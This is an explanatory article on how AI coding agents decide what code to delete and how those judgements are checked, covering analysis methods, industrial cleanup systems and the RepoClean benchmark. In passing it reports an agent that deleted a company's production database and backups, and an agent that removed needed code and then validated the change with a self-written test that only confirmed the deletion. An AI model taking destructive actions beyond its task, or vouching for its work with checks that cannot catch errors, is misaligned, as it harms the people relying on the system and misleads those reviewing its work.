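# Verifying AI coding agents' judgements about code deletion and correctness

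## What dead code is and what a coding agent must judge

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps to finish a programming task. On each pass through a loop, the model receives the task and a record of the steps so far, calls a tool such as a file search or a test run, and receives the tool's output. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) treats this loop as the core component of a coding agent. According to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), the agent decides within the loop what to look up, what to change and how to assess the effects. Agents already do much ordinary software work. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) cites a count of more than 456,000 pull requests (changes submitted for review) that five leading agents opened in over 61,000 repositories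 within six months.

Coding agents sometimes have to remove code, because software accumulates code that no longer does anything useful. Malavolta, Nirghin and colleagues (2023), in *JavaScript Dead Code Identification, Elimination, and Empirical Assessment*, cite an industrial web application in which 25% of the methods were dead, and another in which developers removed 30% of the files from one part because they were dead. An agent cleaning up such a codebase has to decide which lines can go and then say whether the program still works. It can get either judgement wrong without any visible failure.

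### Three kinds of removable code

Unreachable code is code that no execution can get to. The following Python fragment simplifies an example that Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) give in *DCE-LLM*. Its third line never runs, because `padded` contains at least five characters whatever text comes in:

```python
padded = text + "--end"
if len(padded) == 0:
    print("Empty string")
```

Compilers and code editors easily flag code that follows a return statement. Code behind a condition that can never hold is harder to flag, because the tool has to work out that the condition is always false. Chen and colleagues assembled 62 patterns of unreachable code, and most of them went undetected by both compilers and editors.

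Unused code does run, but nothing uses the result. In the next fragment the second line computes a label that the program then ignores:

```python
total = price * quantity
label = name.upper()
return total
```

Deleting that line is nearly safe, but if `name` ever holds no value, the line stops the program with an error, and without it the program continues. An unused line can also be a sign of a mistake. In the original example from Chen and colleagues, one variable is unused only because the programmer accidentally put quotation marks around its name, so the program stores the name instead of the value. Deleting the variable would not fix that bug.

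Obsolete code may still run, and would do something if it did, but the current program no longer needs it:

```python
def save(data, file):
    if not is_py3: data = convert_python2_keys(data)
    pickle.dump(data, file)
```

The last line writes the data to a file, after the line above it converts the data for Python 2, the older version of the language. The fragment condenses real code from Jedi, a Python library. *RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses that code to illustrate its benchmark of 200 cleanup tasks for agents. The conversion still runs under Python 2, but it became removable when Jedi's developers dropped support for that version. Nobody could infer that decision from these three lines.

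The term "dead code" has no settled meaning. *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2022) compares its definitions in standards for safety-critical software. MISRA C, a widely used set of rules for the C language, reserves the term for operations that run without affecting behaviour and explicitly excludes unreachable code. DO-178C, an aviation standard, applies it to code that cannot run. Chen and colleagues use one term for both, and that broad sense is convenient for judging deletions, since removing either kind should leave the program's behaviour unchanged. Obsolete code falls outside this sense because removing it takes away something the program could do, which is acceptable only if nobody needs it any more.

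### Reading the code and watching it run

Static analysis examines code without running it. It usually uses a call graph, a diagram with a node for each function and an edge wherever one function can call another. Malavolta and colleagues illustrate it with a program of three functions. The top level calls `a`, and `a` sets a timer that calls `b` after six seconds. Nothing calls `c`. An analysis starts from the top level, follows every edge, marks `a` and `b` as reachable, and reports `c` as dead.

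Finding all the edges is harder than following them. JavaScript and Python both let a program build a function's name as text at run time and then call the function with that name, so a call can happen without appearing in the code as a call to that function. According to Malavolta and colleagues, no current technique builds complete and correct call graphs for JavaScript without restricting how people write it or making strong assumptions. Python causes similar trouble. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) examines a static detector for faults in code that calls language models. It attributes 14 of the detector's errors to settings that come from elsewhere in the project or are supplied at run time, and another 12 to execution paths that cross function boundaries, including calls selected only at run time.

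Dynamic analysis records which code executes when a program runs, in tests or in daily use. It catches functions that the program looks up by name, because it records every function that runs, however it was called. But the record covers only the period and inputs observed. Industrial deletion systems such as the one in Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) therefore combine dynamic analysis with static analysis.

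An invented example shows both blind spots. A function named `build_tax_report` sits in a company's main repository. Once a quarter, a scheduler calls it, using a name read from a configuration file in another repository. A coding agent tidying the main repository searches it for callers, finds none, and declares the function dead with 95% confidence. The search was accurate for the files it covered, and a record of which files those were, the provenance of the claim, would have exposed the gap. Checking a month of logs would have been unreliable, because a random thirty-day window misses a quarterly run about two times in three.

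### Why no procedure can settle every case

Better tools can narrow these gaps but cannot close them, because no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether a given piece of code is dead. This is a mathematical result whose main ideas date from the 1930s. Bagnara and colleagues explain it through termination, the question of whether a program eventually stops.

Suppose a function `halts` takes any program and any input and always determines correctly whether the program stops on that input. One could then write a short program that reads the text of any program P and uses `halts` to check whether P stops when given its own text as input. If `halts` returns "yes", the short program loops forever; if it returns "no", the short program stops at once. When the short program runs on its own text, a "yes" from `halts` therefore makes it loop and a "no" makes it stop. Either answer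 is wrong, so `halts` cannot exist.

The same argument applies to dead code. For any program with a fixed input, we can insert a call to a new function, `marker`, just before every point where the program can finish. `marker` runs exactly when the program stops, so it is dead exactly when the program runs forever. A perfect detector of dead code could therefore be used to implement `halts`.

The impossibility is one-sided. A single run that reaches a line proves that the line is alive, but no number of runs that miss it proves that it is dead, because the next run might reach it. A sound tool therefore needs a "don't know" result as well as yes and no. Bagnara and colleagues note that several tools lack one, so undecided cases become false alarms or missed findings. The agent in the invented example made much the same mistake when it called the code dead after an incomplete search.

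Many particular cases remain easy, and a team can make more of them easy by restricting what its programmers may write. MISRA C forbids functions that call themselves, but no tool can check that rule in every case. Bagnara and colleagues point out that a tool could do so if the rule ignored reachability and also banned function pointers, which let C programs choose which function to call at run time. Similarly, a company that banned calls by name across repositories could trust an agent's search for callers far more.

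### "This code can go" and "my change is correct"

An agent that removes code claims both that the code can go and that its change is correct. The first claim is about the program before the edit, and about the people and systems that depend on it, while the second is about the program after the edit.

Judging that code can be deleted is different from judging that it is dead. Obsolete code can be deleted even though it still runs, while some dead code is better kept. Bagnara and colleagues give the example of a loop that transmits the eight bits of a byte and shifts a mask after each bit. The eighth shift has no effect, so it is dead in the strict sense, but rewriting the loop to avoid it would almost certainly make the code worse.

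An agent can be right that a function is dead and still delete a line that is needed elsewhere. Proving the change correct is also impossible in general, since Bagnara and colleagues show that a procedure for deciding whether two programs always behave alike could again be used to decide whether a program terminates.

The problem is worse when one false premise supports both claims. Yuan and colleagues describe a run in which the model Kimi K3, working on a project named explainshell, deleted a method that the current version still required. The model then wrote its own test, which passed, but the test checked only that the method was gone, not whether deleting it was right. One of the benchmark's test files, which had passed before the edit, failed when it called the missing method.

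### Four outcomes and what the errors cost

For any one piece of code, the decision can turn out in four ways:

| | Agent deletes it | Agent keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody needs the code** | Correct deletion | Missed deletion |
| **Something still needs the code** | Wrong deletion | Correct retention |

Kimi's run was a wrong deletion. Yuan and colleagues also report a missed deletion, from the Jedi project. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept an obsolete method for saving an object's state and added a new method for restoring that state. The reference patch, which is the known correct removal, deleted the old method. In over-deletion, the agent removes the whole target and also code outside it, which may include code that the program needs. Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, found that models deleted too little in most failures and sometimes deleted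 too much.

A missed deletion usually adds maintenance work. Norman (2023) explains on Google's testing blog that the automated test system keeps running tests for the dead code, and that engineers who make changes across the codebase also update programs that nobody runs. Each piece of dead code adds little work, and someone can still delete it next month. Version control also lets someone restore wrongly deleted code, but they first have to notice the failure and trace it to a change that may be months old.

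A mistaken deletion at Debian, a Linux distribution, took almost two years to discover. Cox (2008), in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco*, reconstructs how a maintainer tried to silence a debugging tool's warnings about OpenSSL, a cryptography library. The warnings pointed to two nearly identical lines. One was already optional, so it seemed reasonable that the other was inessential too. The maintainer asked on the developers' mailing list, received two encouraging replies, and removed the other line, which fed unpredictable data into the random number generator. Without it, the only input that still varied was the number the operating system assigns to each running process, so the program that creates login keys could produce only 32,767 different keys of a given type and size.

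How sure an agent should be before deleting code depends on the difference in harm between a wrong deletion and a missed one. Let *p* be the probability that something still needs the code, *W* the harm from a wrong deletion and *M* the harm from a missed one. Deleting has the lower expected harm when *pW* < (1 − *p*)*M*. For `build_tax_report`, the agent's 95% confidence puts *p* at 0.05, so deletion makes sense only if a missing tax report would do less than 19 times as much harm as keeping an idle function. It would almost certainly do more. The calculation also assumes that the agent is calibrated, meaning that code it declares dead with 95% confidence is dead about 95 times in 100.

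*M* is not always small, however. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, documents a missed deletion that cost a trading firm over $460 million. Knight had stopped using a feature called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code "present and callable" in its order system. In 2005 it moved the counter that Power Peg relied on to stop when an order was complete, and did not retest the old code. In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused its activation flag, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. On that server the flag activated the old code, which could no longer stop when an order was complete and turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders within 45 minutes. Upkeep is a fair estimate of *M* for code that cannot run, but it can be far too low for obsolete code that something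 can still call.

### Oracles and silent errors

Whether anyone notices a bad deletion depends on the oracle, which is whatever decides if a program's behaviour is right. The oracle can be a test suite or a trusted earlier version of the program. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes a technique used at Google that runs two versions on the same input and compares their behaviour. The earlier version is a natural oracle for dead code, since deleting dead code should not change behaviour at all. For obsolete code, somebody has to specify which behaviour the deletion should end and exempt it from the comparison. An oracle covers only the behaviour that somebody exercises and checks.

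Errors that escape the oracle are often silent, meaning that the wrong result raises no error message and looks like a normal success. Debian's weakened generator went on producing numbers that looked random. Cox could think of no randomness test on a single process that would have caught the fault, because the fault was that different machines produced the same numbers. Some agent failures, by contrast, are obvious. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, along with the backups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and that some rental companies could not find records for people arriving to pick up cars.

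Deleting `build_tax_report` could cause a visible error or a silent failure. If no test in the main repository calls the function, every test passes when the agent removes it. At the end of the quarter, the scheduler looks up a name that no longer exists. If it stops with an error, the company finds out up to three months late. If it skips names it cannot find and records the run as complete, the company finds out when somebody asks for the report.

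## Collecting evidence that code is unused

The agent in the invented example declared `build_tax_report` dead after a single search for callers. A fuller investigation takes six steps:

1. List the entry points, the places where execution can begin.
2. Build a call graph from them.
3. Find groups of functions that call only each other.
4. Add records of what has run.
5. Look for callers outside the repository.
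6. Delete in dependency order, so that no caller outlives the thing it calls.

If any of these steps finds a caller, that is a reason to keep the code, or at least to ask why the call is there. Finding no caller is weak evidence that the code is unused until somebody knows which calls the step cannot detect.

### Entry points

Entry points are the places where execution can begin, such as a main function, a web request handler, or a scheduled job. Other code runs only if some path leads to it from an entry point, so if an analysis misses one, any code reachable only from there looks dead. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) reports this problem in two of the five Python projects considered. The project fabric declares its entry point in package metadata, so an analysis that looked for it in the code reached only 1 of 81 functions, even with a hand-built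 call graph. The entry script of autojump lacks the usual `.py` extension, and the call graphs left it out.

Frameworks add their own entry points. Spring, a Java framework, creates objects at startup and passes them to the code that needs them, a technique called dependency injection, so a class can be in constant use even if no other file mentions it. In *I Used an AI Agent to Delete 5,000 Lines of Dead Code*, a developer writing as yunjeongiya therefore forbade the agent to report any class that carried one of 18 Spring labels. The rule protects live services but also keeps every dead class that carries a label.

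A published library has callers that its developers cannot see, so no search inside the repository can show that a public function is unused. Analysts commonly treat all the library's public functions as entry points, so the analysis can identify only private functions as dead.

### The call graph and the calls it misses

A static call graph shows which functions might run, but it can miss some. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski measured how often this happens in two small command-line programs, asciinema and Sublist3r. They built each program's call graph with Joern, a code-analysis tool, and listed the functions that no path reached. Then they ran the programs and recorded which functions executed. In asciinema, Joern's graph left 123 of 134 functions unreachable, but 113 of those 123 ran. The project's own integration script alone ran 86 of them. In Sublist3r, 19 of 24 supposedly unreachable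 functions ran.

The two programs are not a representative sample of Python programs, because the researchers chose cases where Joern's graph differed from the one built by hand. The handmade graph was also unreliable, since both graphs showed 66 functions in asciinema as unreachable and 57 of them ran.

Much of the damage in asciinema came from a few lines like these, simplified here:

```python
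parser.set_defaults(cmd=RecordCommand)
command = args.cmd(args)
command.execute()
```

The first line stores a class as a value, the second creates an object from whatever class the program stored, and the third calls a function on that object. The code never names `RecordCommand.execute`, so the graph has no edge to it or to anything it calls. Restoring four missing edges made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. Python also calls functions where the code shows no call, such as when a program reads certain attributes or enters a `with` block.

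Gaps are also common in larger samples. *DyPyBench* (2024) found that 51% of the calls observed at run time across 39 Python projects were missing from the static graph. According to Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, most of the missing calls are on Python's built-in types, so the figure does not mean that half of a project's own functions look dead. They also cite a study of 31 Java programs in which the static graphs had a median recall of 88%.

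Java programs can use reflection to load a class by its name, and static analysis can miss the resulting calls. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) gives an example from the analysis tool OPAL. OPAL resolves a reflective call when the class name appears as fixed text, but does not when the name is in a variable, even if the line above sets that variable to `"Target"`. It then omits the call from its call graph without a warning, so a user may mistake the called function for dead code.

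CGRizz finds calls missing from the static call graph by comparing the graph with a recorded run. A language model then proposes a cause for each missing call. If a test case and a runtime check confirm the cause, CGRizz keeps a warning at the line in the analysis tool's code where the analysis fails. On programs not used in this training, the warnings flagged between 74% and 92% of the missing calls. A coding agent given the reports rewrote programs to avoid the patterns that caused the gaps, and it resolved 30 of 47 missing calls without breaking the programs.

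Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried a simpler method, changing "unreachable" to "unknown" when the function itself looked suspicious, for example because its name marked it as private. Their rule corrected 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema, but none of the five that concerned security warnings. The rule uses only information from the function and its file, while the missing edge may be several calls further up.

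### Groups that call only each other

A search for functions without callers overlooks code like this:

```python
def export_old(rows):
    if rows: retry_old(rows)

def retry_old(rows):
    export_old(rows[1:])
```

If two functions call each other but nothing else calls either of them, each has a caller, yet neither can run. Tracing paths from the entry points, as Malavolta and colleagues do, solves this because it marks neither function as reachable. An early version of Meta's deletion system looked for individual pieces of code with no incoming references. When Meta switched to analysing the whole graph of references, the system removed nearly 50% more dead code from one of the company's largest codebases. The agent that yunjeongiya used searched for one name at a time, so it would have missed groups of unused functions that call each other.

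### Records of use

Usage records can reveal calls that the graph misses, and web servers and schedulers often keep suitable logs. Where they do not, Feathers suggests in *Strategic Code Deletion* adding a probe to the suspect code that records a marker whenever the code runs, and checking periodically whether the marker has appeared.

*The Dynamics of Software Composition Analysis* (2019) notes that every call in a runtime record really happened. If the record shows no calls to a piece of code, the strength of that evidence depends on the period covered. The record must cover about 92 days without a gap to capture a quarterly job, and a full year to capture an annual one. An error handler may go uncalled for much longer simply because nothing has gone wrong.

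Some features are used so rarely that waiting to see whether anyone uses them is impractical. Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023) discusses a feature for an event that takes place once every few years. Meta usually advises deleting such a feature and building a new one for the next event. This advice is based on cost and doesn't imply that the code is dead.

A recorded use does not always mean that somebody needs the code. For example, an endpoint (a web address through which programs make requests) may still receive one request a day while its product is being shut down. In such cases, Meta lets the business decide when to delete the endpoint and lets an engineer override the evidence of use.

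### Callers outside the repository

A function's name can appear in a configuration file, a database job or a program in another language. The repository's call graph doesn't include these references, but a plain text search for the name across every repository the organisation owns can find them all. The search fails when a program assembles the name from parts, and it cannot cover customers' code. It also returns comments and old documentation, so an agent that treats every match as a use may keep unused code.

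Version history helps interpret an empty result. The agent in yunjeongiya's account looked up when the last reference to each candidate disappeared. If somebody removed that reference eight months ago, the function is probably a leftover. If the function is new and has never had a caller, it may be unfinished work.

### Deletion in dependency order

Code should be deleted before the things it depends on. Within one language, the compiler will often report a deletion made in the wrong order, but links between languages are weaker. In a typical sequence that Meta describes for a retired product, engineers delete the phone app's code, then the definitions of the server requests it made, the server's logic, the descriptions of the stored data, and finally the data. Each deletion makes the next one possible. If somebody deletes the data while the code that writes it is still running, that code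 may create more data to delete.

### The steps applied to `build_tax_report`

The function's only caller is a scheduler, which reads the function's name from a configuration file in another repository.

| Step | Result for `build_tax_report` |
|---|---|
| Entry points | Found only if the list includes the scheduler's jobs |
| Call graph | No path leads to it |
| Isolated groups | Stands alone, so it becomes a candidate |
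| Usage records | A run appears if the record covers a full quarter |
| Callers outside the repository | A text search finds the name in the configuration file |

The text search across repositories would have found the caller on the day the agent asked. If the configuration file had held only the word `tax` and the scheduler had built the function's full name around it, the search would have missed the caller too, and the company would have needed the usage record or someone who knew the scheduler. If the company decides it no longer wants the report, it has to remove the schedule entry before the function.

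### SCARF and Sensenmann

Meta and Google had automated much of this procedure before coding agents were widely used. In 2023 Meta described its Systematic Code and Asset Removal Framework (SCARF), which runs these steps daily on hundreds of millions of lines of code.

SCARF extracts dependency graphs from the compilers, down to single variables, and joins the graphs for different languages where one program calls another. It then adds operational logs. For example, a table in the code might link the web address `/photos/` to a class named `PhotosController`. The dependency graph alone cannot show whether anybody uses that link. If the logs show that the address receives no requests, SCARF can remove the table entry and then the class.

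Next, SCARF finds every part of the combined graph that nothing live can reach, including parts that refer only to each other. As a fallback, it searches the text of the codebase for the names of these parts. This leaves some dead code in place, which Meta accepts because it considers wrong deletions worse. SCARF then writes a change request that explains the analysis, and an engineer reviews it. For some languages, Meta trusts the analysis enough to merge the change without review.

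Before SCARF deletes stored data, it also blocks access temporarily to find programs that still need the data. Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023) explains that the system first counts the code references to each type of data and the reads from production, ignoring traffic from backups. If it finds neither, it notifies the responsible team and waits for objections, but doesn't need the team's approval. It then blocks all reads and writes for a period, so a program that still needs the data fails with an error while the data still exist. The block would expose a quarterly job only if it lasted until the job's next run.

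According to Meta's engineering blog, SCARF deleted more than 100 million lines of code over five years in over 370,000 change requests, or roughly 270 lines per request. But the abstract of *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023) says that 104 million lines were deleted in "the last year alone". The blog also says that SCARF removed 12.8 million types of data from 21 systems in a single year. Neither source gives an error rate, though Meta acknowledges that SCARF has sometimes misinterpreted dynamic references and that some of the resulting wrong deletions reached production.

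Google's system, Sensenmann, works mainly with whole programs and libraries. Norman explains that it gets dependencies from Google's build system and reads a log entry from each run of an internal program. If a program has not run for a long time, Sensenmann proposes deleting it together with any libraries that only it uses. Some programs run where Google cannot collect logs, and others exist only as examples, so engineers can put them on a blocklist.

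Tests complicate the method because they keep running dead code. If test runs counted as use, Sensenmann could delete only untested code. It therefore links each library and its test in a loop in the dependency graph, so that they are kept or deleted together. Deciding which test belongs to which library is harder. One test may check a compressor and a decompressor together, while another checks a web server and uses a URL encoder only as a helper. The graphs are identical in both cases, so Sensenmann mostly matches tests to libraries by how similar their names are. By 2023 it was submitting over 1,000 deletions for review each week and had removed nearly 5% of Google's C++ code.

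### What language models add

A language model can run this search without the infrastructure that Meta and Google built. The developer yunjeongiya used an agent that searched 1,574 files in two languages and removed about 356 items, or 5,156 lines, in two hours. The agent twice flagged code that was in use, once because it had searched for calls on the class name `OrderService` when the real caller used a variable named `orderService`. The compiler rejected both deletions and the agent restored the code. The developer reports an error rate of 0.56%, but that counts only mistakes that break the build, and a compiler would not detect a missing function that another program looks up by name.

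Other researchers have trained models to recognise dead code from its text. DCE-LLM, by Chen and colleagues, first uses a small model to classify a piece of code as normal, unused or unreachable. To find the lines responsible, it removes one line at a time and checks whether the predicted probability of dead code falls. If the line contains a condition, it hides the test instead of removing the line. A larger model, also trained on dead code, then explains the suspect lines and writes a correction.

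DCE-LLM reached an F1 score of 94.0% for unused code and 96.7% for unreachable code. F1 combines precision, the share of reports that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases found. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored 41% and 64% on the same test.

Those scores depend heavily on how Chen and colleagues built their dataset. The code comes from submissions to programming contests in Python and Java. For unused code, they took the reports of two existing tools, Vulture and IntelliJ IDEA, as the correct answers, so the 94.0% measures agreement with those tools and cannot show that DCE-LLM improves on them. For unreachable code, they inserted examples of their 62 patterns, using 32 for training and the other 30 for testing. DCE-LLM does go beyond conventional tools here, since IntelliJ IDEA recognised only 18 of the 62. But its small model reads at most 512 tokens (word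 fragments) at once, far too few to look for callers across a repository.

A more basic weakness of judging a function by its own text is that most of the functions flagged for removal can be ones that reviewers keep. *What to Cut?* (Watanabe, Shirai et al., 2026) tried to predict which of 12,343 Python functions that coding agents had added in pull requests would be removed before the merge. Only 2.6% were, or 9.9% in pull requests that somebody revised. The model uses 23 features, such as length, complexity and the number of words in the function's name. Given one removed function and one that survived, it ranks the removed one higher 87% of the time (an AUROC of 0.871). It catches 82.5% of the removals, but its precision is 4.9%, so about 19 of every 20 functions it flags survive. The ranking may help a reviewer decide what to read first, but the flags don't justify deleting a function.

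GPT-4o did much worse, correctly predicting only 2.6% of the removals. In one case it predicted that a function would be kept because the code was clear and followed good practice, but the function was deleted. Whether a program needs a function depends mostly on the rest of the program. GPT-4o was given only the function, and none of the 23 features in the other model records whether anything calls the function.

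### Feature flags known to be stale

A feature flag is a named setting that switches a piece of behaviour on or off while a program runs. Companies use flags to release a feature to a few users first and to compare versions. Once everybody has the feature, or the company has abandoned it, the flag is stale and one branch of the code it controls is obsolete.

Removing a stale flag is easier than an open-ended search for dead code. The agent can start from the flag's name and look up which setting is live in a management system outside the code, so it doesn't have to prove that no caller exists anywhere. In the cleanup tasks of Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, the agent has to work out which code is obsolete.

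Uber's tool Piranha treats a feature flag as stale if nobody has changed it for a set period, such as eight weeks. *Introducing Piranha* (Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan, 2020) points out that an unchanged flag may still be needed, because developers keep some flags as emergency switches for features that everybody already has. Piranha therefore sends each proposed deletion to the flag's author, who can reject it.

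Piranha itself uses fixed rules and no language model. It takes the flag's name and the setting to keep, finds the flag in the parsed code, replaces it with true or false, and simplifies the conditions around it. It also deletes tests for the other setting. Uber decided against a full analysis of what code becomes unreachable afterwards because Uber could not predict how much manual work would remain. Piranha also doesn't handle flags that hold a number or anything else other than true or false. By 2020 it had removed around 2,000 flags.

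Google later gave part of this work to its Gemini model. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into finding the flag, deleting the references, simplifying the conditions, removing newly dead code and updating the tests. An ordinary code search finds the flag in the main program, but test authors often give it a slightly different name, so Gemini first marks the matching variables in the tests. It then makes the deletions in response to a second request, which includes the flag's final value. Tests remained the hardest part, especially where one test combined several flags. The paper gives no separate success rate for flags.

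### DoorDash's system

*Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) reports that DoorDash, a delivery company, has over 56,000 feature flags in 623 repositories and adds about 2,300 a month. In May 2026, 1,659 were stale, meaning that nobody had changed them for 90 days, the code still referred to them, and they were neither retired nor on an exclusion list. Engineers estimate that removing one by hand takes one to two hours.

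Chandratre and Datar considered Piranha unsuitable because DoorDash spreads each flag over three layers. One file holds the flag's name, another has a function that reads its value, and the business code receives that function through dependency injection. Some flags also hold text or numbers. The researchers base their judgement on how the code is organised and give no measured results for Piranha on DoorDash's code.

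In the first phase, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 collects the tickets for stale flags, looks up each flag's current state, searches the code for references, and proposes a value to keep. An engineer confirms or corrects that value. In the second phase, a separate agent running Claude Opus 4.6 handles each flag. It replaces the flag with the confirmed value, removes the dead branch and the supporting functions, updates the tests, and opens a pull request once its local checks pass.

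The rollout data decide which branch survives. A simplified example shows why the code alone is not enough:

```python
if flags.get("enable_feature_x", default=False):
    handle_new_path()
else:
    handle_old_path()
```

The default is `False`, so an agent that reads only this code might keep the old path. The old path is the one to delete if the management system shows that 100% of users have the feature, and the new path is the one to delete if it shows 0%. *Automating Feature-Flag Cleanup at Scale with a Multi-Agent LLM System* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) also describes an experiment that the company abandoned after it reached 60% of users. Both branches are then live, so the engineer has to complete or reverse the rollout before the cleanup can go ahead.

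Four safeguards apply in the second phase:

- Each agent works in its own copy of the files. In early trials without separate copies, agents edited the same files at once and corrupted each other's changes.
- A session ends after one hour.
- Tests must execute at least 95% of the changed lines.
- A static checker named Detekt looks for style faults and common errors.

None of the four can show whether the agent kept the right branch. If the agent were given the wrong value, it would delete the live branch and its tests, and the remaining tests could well pass. The rollout data and the engineer's check protect against that error.

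Chandratre and Datar evaluated the 50 most recent removals as of April 2026:

| Complexity | Flags | Accepted at once | Accepted after revision | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 18 | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| Complex | 26 | 11 | 11 | 4 |
| All | 50 | 31 (62%) | 14 (28%) | 5 (10%) |

On average, a removal took 13.8 minutes and cost $4.79. Six of the 14 revisions were for insufficient test coverage. In some of those cases the agent had miscalculated the coverage, and DoorDash's automated checks caught the error. The paper attributes the other eight revisions to leftover dead code in one passage, but mostly to incorrect changes to tests in another.

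All five failures were missed deletions. The agent removed most of the dead code but overlooked one or two links in a long chain of function calls that passed along the flag's value, and an engineer finished the work. The researchers observed no regressions in any of the 50 pull requests, though they do not say how long they watched the code after merging. Fifty cases are also too few to rule out an occasional wrong deletion. If 6% of removals caused a regression, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none in 50.

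## Testing whether agents find obsolete code in a whole repository

DoorDash tells its agents which flag to remove. RepoClean, a benchmark that Yuan and colleagues released in November 2026, measures how well agents find and remove obsolete code across a whole repository without being told which code is obsolete. The best of the seven models tested resolved 23% of the tasks.

### How the researchers build a task

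To score a cleanup, the researchers need to know which lines are obsolete. They work this out from deletions that developers have already made:

1. They run the test files of a project's current version and keep those that pass as validation tests.
2. They compare the current version with one from up to 750 commits earlier, and extract functions, classes and parts of functions that developers have since deleted.
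3. They reinsert this code into the current version.
4. They run the validation tests again and keep the task only if a test file that passed before now fails.
5. They remove the project's history and the validation tests, then ask an agent to clean up.

The researchers extract code only from places where developers deleted lines and added none. Reinserting that code therefore leaves every current line intact, and deleting it again restores the current version exactly. This deletion is the reference patch, which on average removes 257 lines from 16 files. The 200 tasks come from 34 popular Python projects.

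An agent with the project's history could find the answer by comparing versions, so the researchers replace the history with a single commit, set the same date on every file, and block internet access. In the prompt, they tell the agent that the repository contains code reintroduced from an older version, but not where it is. The CanItDelete benchmark instead gives the model a file and a deletion request, because Ebrahimi and colleagues designed it to test deletion in isolation.

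The task is harder than ordinary maintenance because the agent cannot see the validation tests, which include every test file that passed in the current version. It has only the test files that did not pass, plus any tests it writes itself. A developer doing the same cleanup would normally have the passing tests.

### Recovery, resolution and deletion recall

Yuan and colleagues score each run in three ways. Let *F* be the validation test files that fail before the agent starts and *A* those that pass when it finishes. Let *G* be the non-blank lines that the reference patch deletes and *D* the non-blank lines that the agent deletes. Vertical bars around a set mean the number of items in it.

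- **Recovery** = |*F* ∩ *A*| / |*F*|, the share of failing test files that now pass. It drops to zero if any test file that passed at the start fails at the end.
- **Resolution** = 1 if every validation test file passes at the end, and 0 otherwise.
- **Deletion recall** = |*G* ∩ *D*| / |*G*|, the share of obsolete lines that the agent deleted.

For example, an invented billing program has ten reinserted lines. Three form a branch in the function that adds up an invoice, five form an old currency converter that only this branch calls, and two add an obsolete column to an export. The branch makes three test files fail, and the column makes a fourth fail. A fifth file, which tests rounding, still passes.

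| What the agent deletes | Recovery | Resolution | Deletion recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The branch and the column, but not the converter | 4/4 = 100% | 1 | 5/10 = 50% |
| The branch and the converter, but not the column | 3/4 = 75% | 0 | 8/10 = 80% |
| All ten lines, and a rounding function still in use | 0%, because the rounding test now fails | 0 | 10/10 = 100% |

The agent with the lowest deletion recall was the only one that resolved the task. It left behind five lines of dead code, but no test depends on them. The agent with perfect recall broke the program. Deletion recall does not penalize extra deletions, so an agent that erased the entire repository would also score 100%. An agent that moved an obsolete function to another file would also get credit, because the function's lines would no longer be in their original position.

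### Results for seven models

Each model had 60 minutes per task. The table shows averages over the 200 tasks. Its last column is the share of each model's unresolved runs that ended at the time limit.

| Model | Resolved | Recovery | Deletion recall | Failures at time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.5% | 67.6% | 71.0% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 17.5% | 72.5% | 70.7% | 38% |
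| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.5% | 67.4% | 70.2% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 13.5% | 68.7% | 65.5% | 58% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.5% | 58.4% | 52.2% | 76% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1.0% | 23.1% | 14.3% | 5% |

GPT-6 Astra deleted about three quarters of the obsolete lines in an average task, yet it resolved fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Its success rate generally fell as the reference patch grew longer or touched more files. Only 2.1% of the models' 1,201 unresolved runs deleted no lines. In 12.4% of those unresolved runs, or about 149, the agent reached a deletion recall of at least 90% but left some test file failing, either because the few remaining lines caused the failure or because the agent had damaged something else.

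Yuan and colleagues could measure regressions in only 113 tasks, because in the other 87 the reinserted code made every validation test file fail, so there were no passing files left to break. The seven models made 791 runs on those tasks, and 115 runs, about one in seven, caused a regression. In 72 of these the agent also repaired at least one failing test file, so a reviewer who looked only at how many tests the agent had fixed could miss a wrong deletion.

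The real number of wrong deletions is probably higher, because the three scores don't distinguish between two reasons a test file might fail both before and after the cleanup. The agent may have left obsolete code in place, or it may have removed the obsolete code along with something the test needs.

### What changes with the instructions

Yuan and colleagues varied the prompt for three of the models on a subset of 40 tasks. In one experiment, they listed the files that contained obsolete code. In the other, they replaced the cleanup request with a general one, telling the agent that the repository was not working correctly and asking it to fix it.

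| Model | Measure | Cleanup request | With file list | General repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Resolved | 15.0% | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| | Deletion recall | 69.5% | 84.6% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Resolved | 20.0% | 17.5% | 10.0% |
| | Deletion recall | 69.7% | 77.1% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Resolved | 10.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% |
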